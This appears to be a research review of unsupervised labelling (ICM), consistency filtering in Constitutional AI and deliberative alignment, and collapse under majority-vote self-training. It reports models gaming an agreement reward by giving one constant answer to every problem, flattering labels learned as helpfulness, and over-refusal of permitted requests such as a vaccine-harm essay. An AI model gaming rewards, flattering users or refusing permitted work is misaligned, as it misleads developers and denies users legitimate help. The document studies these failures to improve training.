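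Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposing claims. The first pair is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the reverse. The second is that cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Avoiding contradictions means marking exactly one claim in each pair as true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Given the model's idea of harmlessness, the labels are easiest to predict when they rank both honesty and correct code as more harmless. Ranking both as less harmless also avoids contradictions, but those labels are less probable.

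Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give eight random examples random labels.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable after reading the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the permitted combinations of labels and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Accept the change if U rises. If U falls by d, accept it with probability exp(−d/T), where T shrinks during the search, so that early mistakes can still be undone.

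Repeated sampling shows whether the model's verdict on one pair is stable, while ICM finds the verdict that best fits its verdicts on other pairs. A model might prefer the congratulation every time it sees the restaurant pair alone, but switch to the warning after reading forty pairs in which the franker reply is labelled "more helpful". But if gentle replies are better in most of the set, ICM may wrongly relabel the one pair where the blunt reply was better. ICM keeps every example and changes the labels, so it can't set doubtful cases aside.

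### Results on helpfulness, safety and moral judgements

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 70B on about 2,000 labels for response pairs from Alpaca, a dataset in which people compared responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. Accuracy was 68.0% with ICM's labels, 65.5% with human labels, and 65.2% with labels chosen by majority vote among ten GPT-4o samples. Each human training label came from one annotator, while each test label was the majority judgement of four, so the model trained on ICM's labels predicted a group's judgement better than the model trained on individual annotators' labels.

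In another test, Wen and colleagues randomly flipped some correct labels until the set was as accurate as ICM's. This set worked less well than ICM's labels as examples in a prompt. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, better match the model's understanding of the task. If so, part of ICM's advantage comes from confirming the model's existing judgements, which is useful only where those judgements are right.

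The researchers also trained an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet's base model. A faster version of ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of outputs, guided only by the rule that the better output should be more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, which they then used to train the assistant through reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, using human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. Anthropic's own reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, gave the two assistants the same average score. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety, and lower on mathematics and code.

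This comparison depends on how well the Opus reward model reflects what people want. RewardBench tests the labels more directly, and there the human-labelled reward model did better on average than the ICM one, which scored 79%. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM was slightly ahead. Human labels of this quality were therefore more useful to the stronger model, which one would not expect if people become less useful as models improve.

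ICM can also label moral judgements. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested it on four open base models in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. On everyday claims, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, its labels matched human ones at least 81% of the time for every model. Results on ETHICS, a set of short moral scenarios, depended on the type of question. For Llama-3.1-8B, ICM raised accuracy from 65% to 86% on common-sense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant. In a separate test of whether models affirm the same rights for different social groups, the error rate was 4.1% with ICM, compared with 12.0% for base models and 9.9% for chat models.

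These are good results for a method without labels, but ETHICS excludes scenarios on which annotators disagreed. A high score therefore shows that the model's judgements match most people's in fairly clear cases. It doesn't measure the model's judgement in cases where people disagree, such as whether a daughter should tell her dying father his prognosis.

Wen and colleagues demonstrate another limit with poems. They built pairs in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and asked the model only which was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. A company's rule about when an assistant must hand a conversation to a human may be just as impossible to guess. Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, their summary of the work, that developers still have to supply a task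 description or a set of principles, because ICM gives them little control over the resulting behaviour.

### Which parts of the method matter

Much simpler methods achieve most of what ICM does. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues measured how much each method closed the performance gap between a base model with no examples in its prompt and the same model with many correctly labelled ones. Examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap, depending on the dataset. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one point of using correct labels. The base model could apparently already predict which responses people prefer, and the example mostly showed it what kind of answer to give.

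Two parts of ICM, *bootstrapping* and removing contradictions, together closed 83% to 100% of the remaining gap. In bootstrapping, the model labels some examples, reads those labels in its prompt, and labels more. When Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned models on the labels, the two together closed 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap.

For Alpaca, removing contradictions is closely related to the swap test. The model scores "A is better" and "B is better" separately, and the higher-scoring claim is labelled true and the other false. Fine-tuning on these labels alone, without any search or examples in the prompt, almost matched fine-tuning on correct labels.

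The simple methods fell behind correct labels when the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Correct labels then improved accuracy by roughly ten points, while the models' own labels mostly brought no improvement, and in some runs accuracy fell to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues' explanation is that a small set of labels brings out what a model already knows, while a large set of correct labels also teaches it something new. They didn't test ICM at this size, but the same explanation would apply to it.

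They had trouble reproducing ICM itself. When they ran it on Alpaca with the published code and settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. A developer without correct labels would not have known when to stop. The method is also slow, because each new label requires the model to reconsider all the existing ones. Labelling 256 examples took hours on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

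### Three stress tests

All these datasets are unusually convenient because about half the claims are true, every claim has an answer, and no other feature stands out more than the one the developer wants. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces datasets without these advantages. It tests bootstrapping instead of ICM, which gives labels of similar accuracy but needs much more compute. It also tests several *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Some probes were trained without labels, and others on an easy labelled task, such as judging which of two numbers is larger.

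The first dataset paired a right and a wrong solution to each GSM8K problem. Canavan and colleagues picked one of the two at random and added a remark that a character agreed with it. The remark gave no information about which solution was right, but it lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The researchers suggest that agreement is more noticeable to the model.

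The methods did worse with naturally occurring features. When the prompt was about whether political statements were factually correct, every method except one group of combined probes gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When it was about sexually explicit content in comments from a news site, the labels from every method except bootstrapping matched toxicity at least as well as they matched explicit content.

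This is a serious problem for labelling helpfulness. Replies that agree with the user often sound helpful, and the restaurant investor clearly hopes to be congratulated. If the model treats agreement as helpfulness, its labels will be repeatable, free of contradictions and easy to predict from each other, but training on them will teach flattery.

The second test used sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them reached an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained on comparing numbers instead of these sequences reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. The effect of imbalance was less predictable in mathematics. Two kinds of probe did worse when every training solution was right, but as well as usual or better when every solution was wrong.

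Real conversations probably resemble the 99% case, since most of them are harmless. Comparing two responses avoids the imbalance, because each pair yields one true claim and one false one. But if both responses are harmless, the model learns nothing about harm from comparing them, so a developer still has to find or create harmful examples.

The third dataset in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) mixed GSM8K solutions with liberal and conservative political claims, which have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and undecided about the politics. The paper measured what share of the variation in a method's scores came from mathematics, where 50% means equal confidence on both. Every method stayed below 60%, including some that separated right solutions from wrong ones well. Bootstrapping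 marked all the liberal answers as correct. Such verdicts would probably pass a repeatability test, and training on them would give the model a political position that nobody chose.

Combining many probes and adding labelled examples from an easier task each helped on some of the tests, but neither was reliable. Canavan and colleagues did not fine-tune any models, and some of their data is artificial, especially the mixture of arithmetic and politics. Still, the failures matter because they would be hard to notice. A developer uses these methods when correct labels are unavailable, and without those labels the developer cannot measure accuracy to find out that the model has learned the wrong thing.

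### Filtering labels that already exist

A developer who already has preference labels can use a model's confidence to decide which to keep. Whether this helps depends on what caused the wrong labels. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested this on summaries and dialogue with a small model from an earlier generation. They treated a larger reward model's judgements as correct, added wrong labels in three ways, and kept only pairs whose rewards differed enough.

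Filtering didn't help when labels were flipped at random, because clear-cut pairs were as likely to be mislabelled as close ones. When the errors fell mostly on close pairs, or came from random error in the reward scores, filtering at a confidence threshold of 0.8 consistently improved the trained model, even though it removed more than half the data. A threshold of 0.99 made the results worse, because too few pairs remained.

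The filter had an advantage over a consistency filter because its confidence came from the same reward model that defined the right answers. Checking whether a model repeats its verdicts could still identify close pairs, since its verdicts vary on them. But none of the three kinds of error represents a judge that reliably prefers the wrong sort of reply, and a filter that keeps repeatable verdicts would keep that judge's mistakes.

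Dropping pairs where the model's verdict differs from the human label could catch some random flips. It would also drop pairs where the person was right and the model was consistently wrong.

### Panels of judges

Using several models as judges helps less than the number of votes suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they are worth about

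```
n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)
```

independent judges for estimating an average error rate. Ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were therefore worth about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right on 92% of general response pairs, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the results were:

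| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open judges | 63% | 0.27 | 3.0 | 66.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 65% | 0.32 | 1.8 | 65.3% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 71% | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Six leading and five open models | 67% | 0.25 | 3.1 | 71.3% |

A majority vote among GPT, Claude and Grok was less accurate than the three models were on average. Adding weaker models improved the vote, presumably because they made different mistakes.

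Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. If a label is wrong, every judge that gets the pair right is counted as making the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among the ten open judges. But those judges made many errors of their own. For judges that are right 92% of the time, a few bad labels could account for a large part of the remaining errors.

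### How consistent are people?

People also reverse themselves when they rate the same pair twice, so a model whose verdicts vary is not necessarily a worse judge than a person. Gao and colleagues collected published error rates for preference labels. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, the rates were 19% to 37% for crowd workers and 15% to 34% for AI judges.

Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy in people either. Wen and colleagues asked five annotators to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. The annotators' labels contained no contradictions, but on the test pairs only 60% were right. A model trained on ICM's labels reached about 80% accuracy, the same as a model trained on correct labels.

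Human inconsistency may still be easier to deal with than a model's. Ford and colleagues cite research showing that people's circular preferences, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, mostly involve options of nearly equal value. Serious violations are rare once researchers allow for random error. A wrong label on a nearly equal pair does little damage, and asking more people will average out much of the error. The gaps that Ford and colleagues found in models remained after averaging, but the test was different and more demanding.

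A developer can compare human and model judgements by having people and the model each judge a few hundred pairs of responses several times. If people's verdicts on a pair vary, a disagreement with the model means little. The pairs worth examining are those where people consistently choose one response and the model consistently chooses the other, because random variation can't explain the difference.

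## Do repeatable critiques make better constitutional training data?

Repeatable critiques are probably better training data when critiques vary because of random error in the critic. When they vary because a principle is unclear or two principles conflict, filtering for repeatability only hides a problem that the developer should fix in the rules. No published experiment appears to have compared a model trained on repeatable critiques with one trained on unfiltered critiques, so the case for filtering depends on studies of judging and answer voting.

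### Where repetition enters Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles about harmlessness, many of them similar. They collected 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, and had a helpful but unguarded model answer each one. The model then critiqued and revised its answer four times, each time using a principle drawn at random. They used the revisions from all four steps as demonstrations.

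Each of these repeated critiques assesses a different text, so they are not resamples. In one example, a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. The first critique was that the model should not have given practical advice, and the revision suggested food banks instead. The second critique was that this reply was perfect. The third was that the model should point out that theft is illegal, which the reply already did. The fourth was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although nobody had mentioned children. To measure resampling consistency, a developer would have to run the critic several times on the same reply with the same principle.

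The wording of the critique request also matters. One standard request was to identify specific ways in which the model's last response was harmful. A model given this request will find fault with almost any response, so agreement among its critiques means little unless the prompt also allows the answer "no fault".

Bai and colleagues tested whether critiques were necessary by also having the model revise its replies without critiquing them first. A preference model trained on human judgements scored both kinds of revision for harmlessness. Critiques helped smaller models but made almost no difference for the largest, which had 52 billion parameters. Many of the large model's critiques were inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original replies. The researchers kept the critique step because critiques might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

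Filtering critiques could have only a limited effect in the original method, because the model trains on the revisions and never on the critiques, and for large models the revisions were about as harmless without any critique. More accurate critiques might help more, especially with a newer model. Still, a developer who wants better demonstrations has more reason to check the revisions than the critiques.

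Bai and colleagues also drew a principle at random each time the model compared two replies. They found that this made the preference model trained on those comparisons notably more robust than using the same principle throughout, but they give no figures. The model judged each pair only once, and the averaging across principles happened during training, when the preference model learned from many similar pairs judged under different principles. The result therefore doesn't show that judging the same pair repeatedly improves its label.

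Repetition could be more useful for correcting overconfident labels. When the judge answered immediately, its probabilities for the two replies were fairly well calibrated, and training on them worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. When the judge reasoned first, it usually stated a choice in its reasoning, so the final probability was close to 0 or 1 even in doubtful cases. Training on these labels made the assistant's responses more extreme. Limiting the probabilities to 20–80% helped slightly, and limiting them to 40–60% helped more.

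The usual reward formula shows why. To match a label that gives reply A a probability t of being better, the preference model needs a difference in scores of

```
r_A − r_B = log( t / (1 − t) )
```

This difference is 4.6 for a label of 99%, but only 0.41 for a label of 60%. Limiting labels to 40–60% stops a single verdict from pushing two replies far apart, but it also gives an obvious case and a doubtful one the same label. Sampling the reasoning several times could restore the distinction. If the judge chose A in seven of eight runs, the label would be 87.5%, and if it chose A in five, 62.5%. Averaging five reasoned judgements slightly improved accuracy on 438 test comparisons, but Bai and colleagues used the 40–60% limit for the training labels instead.

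### Verdicts, faults, principles and revisions

A critique gives a verdict, names a fault, may cite a principle, and leads to a revision. Any of these can vary while the others stay the same.

Suppose the model congratulates the restaurant investor and adds an invented statistic about how many new restaurants make a profit in their first year. A critic reads this reply along with two principles, honesty and care for the user's wellbeing, and can cite either. In eight runs, it always concludes that the reply needs revision, but it names three different faults:

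| Critiques | Fault named | Principle cited | Revised reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No warning that he could lose everything | Care (3), honesty (1) | Warns him |
| 3 | No suggestion to see a financial adviser | Care | Congratulates him and suggests an adviser |
| 1 | Invented statistic | Honesty | Congratulates him without the statistic |

With a threshold of 75%, the result depends on what the filter counts:

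| What the filter counts | Largest group | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 8 of 8 | All eight critiques and revisions |
| Principle cited | 6 of 8 | The six that cite care |
| Fault named | 4 of 8 | Nothing |
| Revised reply (warns or congratulates) | 4 of 8 | Nothing |

The filter on verdicts keeps everything, including four revisions that still congratulate the user. The filter on principles keeps three warnings and three congratulations, and drops the only critique that caught the invented statistic. With the threshold lowered to 50%, the filter on faults would keep only the four warnings. That result is good only because the critic happened to name the most serious fault most often.

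Counting faults also differs from counting answers to a mathematics problem, where different answers contradict each other because only one can be right. The reply about the restaurant has all three faults at once, so critiques that name different faults can all be correct. A fault that appears in one critique out of eight may just be hard to notice.

A better procedure, though untested, might be to collect every fault found in any critique, check each one separately, and write a single revision that corrects the confirmed ones. Repeated verdicts suit these separate checks better than they suit a whole critique, because whether a reply contains an unsupported statistic, for example, is a narrow question with a definite answer.

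*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a related method for judging responses. Its model, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, generates several sets of principles and critiques for the same responses, then combines their scores by voting to produce the final reward. The critiques can differ as long as their scores can be combined, so the vote doesn't determine which critique or revision belongs in a training set.

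### Three causes of disagreement

The critic may be noisy, either because it misreads a sentence in some runs or because the case is so close that small differences in its reasoning change the verdict. More samples or a better critic should help, and dropping the doubtful examples does little harm if the errors are random.

A principle may also be ambiguous. Given the principle "avoid harm", a critic might reject a blunt warning in runs where it counts hurt feelings as harm, and accept it in runs where it doesn't. Resampling can show how often the critic uses each reading but not which one the developer meant, so the developer has to clarify the principle.

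Two clear principles can also conflict. Care for the investor's wellbeing might favour urging him not to invest, while respect for his autonomy might favour giving him the facts and letting him decide. Somebody then has to decide which principle takes priority, or write a rule for such cases.

All three causes can produce the same count. If eight runs split four to four, the critic could be guessing, switching between two readings of a principle, or consistently applying each of two conflicting principles. A developer can tell these apart by running the critic eight times under each principle alone. If the critic always rejects the reply under one principle and always accepts it under the other, the principles conflict. If the verdict varies under a single principle, the developer can spell out each possible reading of it and run the critic again. Stable but opposite verdicts under the two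 readings point to ambiguity, and verdicts that still vary within a reading point to noise.

Bai and colleagues drew principles at random and collected one verdict per pair, so we can't tell whether another principle would have reversed a given verdict. Their principles were mostly variations on harmlessness, so averaging over them probably smoothed out differences in wording. If principles conflicted, the average would depend on how many the developer happened to write on each side.

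### Using disagreement to find defects in the rules

Ambiguous rules seem to be common. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published constitution and had five open models judge whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that replies must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

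They then borrowed two remedies from law. The first was to tell the judges how to read a rule, for example narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, the judges disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no such guidance. The second remedy was to reword the rule. In this experiment, one model judged each conversation under 12 different reading strategies, and a smaller model proposed new wordings that would make the verdicts agree. Disagreement runs from 0, when all the verdicts match, to 1, when they split evenly:

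| Original rule | Disagreement | Reworded rule | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.27 | Must not promote or condone them | 0.03 |
| Must respect everyone's privacy, family and property rights | 0.35 | Must not infringe upon them | 0.10 |
| Must minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.41 | Must prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.03 |

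(The rules are slightly shortened here.)

Most of the seven people who reviewed these rewordings saw no substantial change in meaning. But the first new rule does seem less strict, since a reply with a bread recipe neither promotes nor opposes torture. Much of the original disagreement may have been about whether the rule applied to conversations unrelated to torture. He and colleagues acknowledge that a more consistent rule may still fail to express what its author intended.

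The best evidence on conflicts between rules comes from *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). The researchers generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as a request to promise a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its costs. Twelve models answered, and another model scored how far each answer favoured each value. The researchers used the spread of these scores to measure disagreement among the twelve models.

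Three models judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. The majority of judges flagged all five answers as non-compliant or unclear in 0.7% of cases where the five models disagreed least, and in 9.7% of cases where the five disagreed most. If very different answers all fail, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. In some of these cases, helping the user broke a safety rule, while refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions.

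Any two judges gave the same verdict on only 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 found the resulting curriculum compliant because it contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out two well-established theories was a failure of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that most such disagreements came from different readings of the rules, not from oversights. A filter that kept only unanimous verdicts would discard these cases, which the rule writers most need to see.

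Agreement didn't guarantee compliance either. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues say this breaks the rule to present views from any point on the opinion spectrum, though others might defend the refusal on grounds of accuracy. In another case, every model refused to explain how to build a gun from household items. Only some offered safer ways to protect oneself, but the judges rated all the answers compliant.

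Both studies compared different models or different instructions. Resampling a single critic would reveal less, because a critic that interprets an ambiguous rule the same way every time has perfect verdict repeatability, and only a second reader would show that the rule has another interpretation.

### Filtering against a written policy

OpenAI has trained its reasoning models on examples that a reward model checked against a written policy. In *Deliberative alignment* (2024), a model receives a prompt with the relevant safety policy, reasons about the policy and answers. The reward model, which is also given the policy, then filters these examples. OpenAI removes the policy text from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and answers, so that the model learns to recall the policy when it isn't in the prompt.

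Here the reasoning is part of the training data, so a wrong reason does more damage than it would in Constitutional AI. The model might correctly refuse a dangerous request but cite a principle that doesn't apply, and a grader that checks only the refusal would accept the example. A filter for such data should therefore also check the cited principle.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a later version of the method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. A judge model with access to the policy again removes examples with unsafe answers. The trained model can answer fully, give only general guidance, or refuse and offer alternatives. During reinforcement learning, the reward is the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. A filter that kept answers a judge consistently rated "safe" would probably favour bare refusals,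 because the judge has little reason to doubt that they are safe. Multiplying by the helpfulness score counters this preference by lowering the reward for unhelpful answers.

OpenAI's summary of deliberative alignment doesn't specify how to combine repeated runs of the grader, but the choice makes a large difference. Suppose the grader passes a good example in 90% of runs. It passes a doubtful bad example in 30% of runs, and a bad example of a kind it fails to recognise in 95%. If the runs are independent, the chance that each example enters the training data is:

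| Rule | Good example | Doubtful bad example | Unrecognised bad example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 90% | 30% | 95% |
| At least three passes in four runs | 95% | 8% | 99% |
| Four passes in four runs | 66% | 1% | 81% |

Requiring three passes improves on a single run for the first two kinds of example. Requiring four removes almost all the doubtful bad examples but also discards a third of the good ones. An unrecognised bad example is then more likely to survive than a good one.

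### The blind-spot objection

*On Deliberative Alignment*, an essay about OpenAI's method, objects that a model that judges its own outputs during training will magnify any mistakes in its starting values. Careful reasoning about the rules helps the model follow them if it already agrees with its developers about what is right, but otherwise could make it better at doing the wrong thing.

A critic that doesn't recognise flattery as a fault will approve a flattering reply every time. A model trained with the same critic in every round inherits this blind spot. If each newly trained model instead becomes the next critic, the blind spot can also spread to cases that the first critic would have caught.

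One counterargument is that people write the principles, so the critiques don't depend on the critic model alone. A rule such as "warn users about serious financial risks" can lead the critic to flag a fault it would otherwise miss. The principles are therefore partly an external check, but the critique still depends on the critic's judgment of what counts as a serious risk and whether a reply warns the user clearly enough. Specific rules leave less room for that judgment than broad ones such as "be honest".

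People can also write more of the standard themselves. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected explicit scoring criteria from a crowd for prompts on which people disagree. Scores based on these criteria predicted held-out human rankings. Such criteria let us inspect why people prefer a response, but they represent only the people who took part.

Human evaluation after training is another check. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare their models in conversation, and the workers judged the models trained with AI harmlessness labels to be more harmless than those trained with human labels. The judge's blind spots therefore did not outweigh the benefits on those prompts. The evaluation also showed that, after too much training, the models became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to many replies.

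*On Deliberative Alignment* accepts that human evaluation outside the training loop has some value, but argues that it mostly catches the same problems as existing methods. *SpecEval* (2025) is a weaker external check because it uses a company's own model to judge whether the company's models follow its rules. Failing such a test is informative, but a model would pass despite a blind spot if the judge shared it.

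An audit of critiques therefore has to include unanimous ones. If a critic misses a serious fault in 1% of the examples it approves unanimously, a random check of 100 of those examples has a 63% chance of finding at least one miss, and a check of 300 has a 95% chance. This assumes that the human auditors recognise the fault.

### The nearest experiment

Zhang's *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering* describes a Stanford student project that cleaned constitutional training data without measuring repeatability. An earlier attempt to apply Constitutional AI to Llama-3 8B had cut the attack success rate from 71% to 42%, but its final model repeated friendly closing sentences and emojis until it reached its length limit, apparently because many of the revisions it trained on contained repeated emojis.

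In the student project, GPT-4o-mini removed the repetition from the revisions, and later from the response pairs for DPO, without changing whether a reply complied or refused. Training then ran smoothly, and by the end the model gave the preferred response a higher implicit reward in 68% of pairs. Zhang reports no tests of the trained model's helpfulness or safety, so the benefit remains unproven. A consistency filter might well have made the original problem worse, because a friendly ending that appears in nearly every sample makes the revisions look more alike.

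Results from other tasks are only indirect evidence of how well filtering critiques would work. The small gain from averaging five reasoned judgements suggests that repetition can reduce noise in verdicts. But the moderate threshold that worked best for Prasad and colleagues in mathematics may not suit critiques, because a critic's mistakes about conduct are less likely to vary between samples than mistakes in mathematics.

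A direct test could start with several thousand replies and eight critiques of each, all under the same principle. The developer would train three models on equal numbers of revisions, chosen at random for the first, by the critiques' agreement on the verdict for the second, and by their agreement on the fault for the third. A fourth model would train on revisions that corrected every confirmed fault. People who had not seen the critiques would then judge the models' replies to new prompts, including some replies with faults that the critic had rarely named.

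## When does training on consistent outputs entrench existing behaviour?

Training on a model's most consistent outputs makes its most frequent response to a prompt even more frequent, which researchers call *sharpening*. Sharpening becomes *entrenchment* when the developer wanted to change that response. Long training runs that reward a model for giving matching answers when resampled on the same problem can also affect its behaviour across problems, and the model sometimes ends up giving the same answer to all of them.

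### How agreement sharpens a model

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He and colleagues derive sharpening from the usual objective of reinforcement learning for language models:

```
average reward − β · KL(model in training ‖ reference model)
```

The second term penalises drift from a reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The model that maximises this objective gives each response y the probability

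```
π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z
```

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reward is 1 for responses that match the majority answer and 0 for all others. If the majority answer had a total probability of p under the reference model, its new probability is

```
p' = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)
```

This multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). With β = 1, p rises from 0.40 to 0.64. If each trained model becomes the reference for the next round, two more rounds raise p to 0.83 and then 0.93. The formula does not depend on whether the majority answer is right, so a wrong answer would gain just as much.

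The growth from 0.64 to 0.93 depends on updating the reference model. If the original model remained the reference, the optimum would stay at 0.64 however long training lasted. But a fixed reference limits entrenchment only if the penalty is strong enough. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used a penalty coefficient of 0.001, which would multiply the odds by e^1000 at the optimum.

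He and colleagues prove that repeated rounds drive p towards 1 if each round raises p and the majority answer stays the same throughout. In the limit, the model behaves like the original model restricted to responses that reach the majority answer. Real training usually takes one small step per round, so it moves only part of the way to that round's optimum.

They checked the theorem on four mathematics problems, drawing 1,024 samples at every step so that chance would barely affect the majority vote. The majority answer never changed, and over 50 steps its share rose from 7–15% to about 99%. An answer that starts with a small share can therefore become almost the only one the model gives. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly proves that a majority reward makes the most probable answer certain, whether or not it is correct.

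The assumption of a stable majority is less safe with eight samples. If one answer has a probability of 45% and another 40%, the 40% answer will often win the first vote. Training then raises its probability, so chance in an early round can determine which answer the model ends up giving. Training on other problems can also change the majority, because the model uses the same weights for every problem.

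### Rising agreement and falling accuracy

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At each step, the model answered a batch of problems several times and received a reward for every response that matched the majority answer. On three sets of competition problems, it initially matched or outperformed a model trained on the correct answers. Its accuracy then fell while its agreement reward kept rising. Changing the temperature, batch size, drift penalty or number of samples mostly affected when this happened. Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

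Shafayat and colleagues had found the same pattern a year earlier with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On the same set of problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about twice its starting level, then dropped. By the end, the model wrote nearly random text followed by an answer that hardly depended on the question. They point out that such a model optimally solves the training objective, because always giving the same answer guarantees agreement across samples. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines under majority voting in Qwen3-1.7B-Base and two other Qwen models.

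*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions. One question asked for a sugar solution of a certain concentration, and another asked for the maximum speed of a wheel. The model's reasoning reached the correct results, 68.4 grams and τ₀/k, but it gave 0 as its final answer to both. It received the full reward because all its samples agreed on 0. The model could evidently still do much of the reasoning, but training had taught it to give a different final answer.

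A developer watching only the agreement reward would think this training was going well. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small set of labelled problems to decide when to stop training. They also found that the agreement reward and the model's distance from its starting point both jumped when accuracy began to collapse. These jumps could serve as a warning when no labels are available.

### What a wrong vote does to other problems

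He and colleagues trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 problems, one at a time. They rewarded confident responses rather than agreement with the majority vote, but their theory predicts sharpening in both cases. For 22 problems, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. For the other three, the model's preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

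More surprisingly, when the model was trained separately on six problems for which the highest-reward response was usually wrong, its answers to those problems stayed mostly wrong, but its answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. These were the two problems that had improved in the earlier test, so the model's most confident responses to them were already likely to be right, and making the model more decisive in general was enough to correct its answers.

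A separate experiment trained a model using majority votes on 32 problems, chosen so that nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers were correct, yet the model had improved on two sets of competition problems.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* offers an explanation based on how a training step adds up the updates from a whole batch of prompts. With 64 to 128 prompts in a batch, a prompt's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own problem, and the effect of many wrong labels depends mainly on whether they push the model in the same direction. If 100 wrong labels push equally hard, their combined push is 100 times that of one label when they all push the same way, but only about ten times when their directions are unrelated, because most of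 the effect cancels.

In five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the average update from majority labels pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the update from correct labels. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 prompts in the first batch. The researchers estimated that the update from the whole batch still made right answers more likely on 82% of those prompts. Randomly flipping 30% of the correct labels weakened the update without changing its direction. Flipping the same share by a single rule, which penalised long correct responses and rewarded short wrong ones, ruined the update.

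These measurements cover single updates rather than a whole training run, and training on correct labels still gave better final results. They also concern mathematics, where wrong answers usually have little in common.

### Why more problems can cause collapse

He and colleagues found that training with agreement rewards on more problems made collapse more likely, although more data normally protects a model against learning the quirks of a few examples. They trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems for 600 steps. Training was stable with up to 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512. They suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much elsewhere. Consistent with this, the model drifted about twice as far from its starting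 point with 512 problems as with 32.

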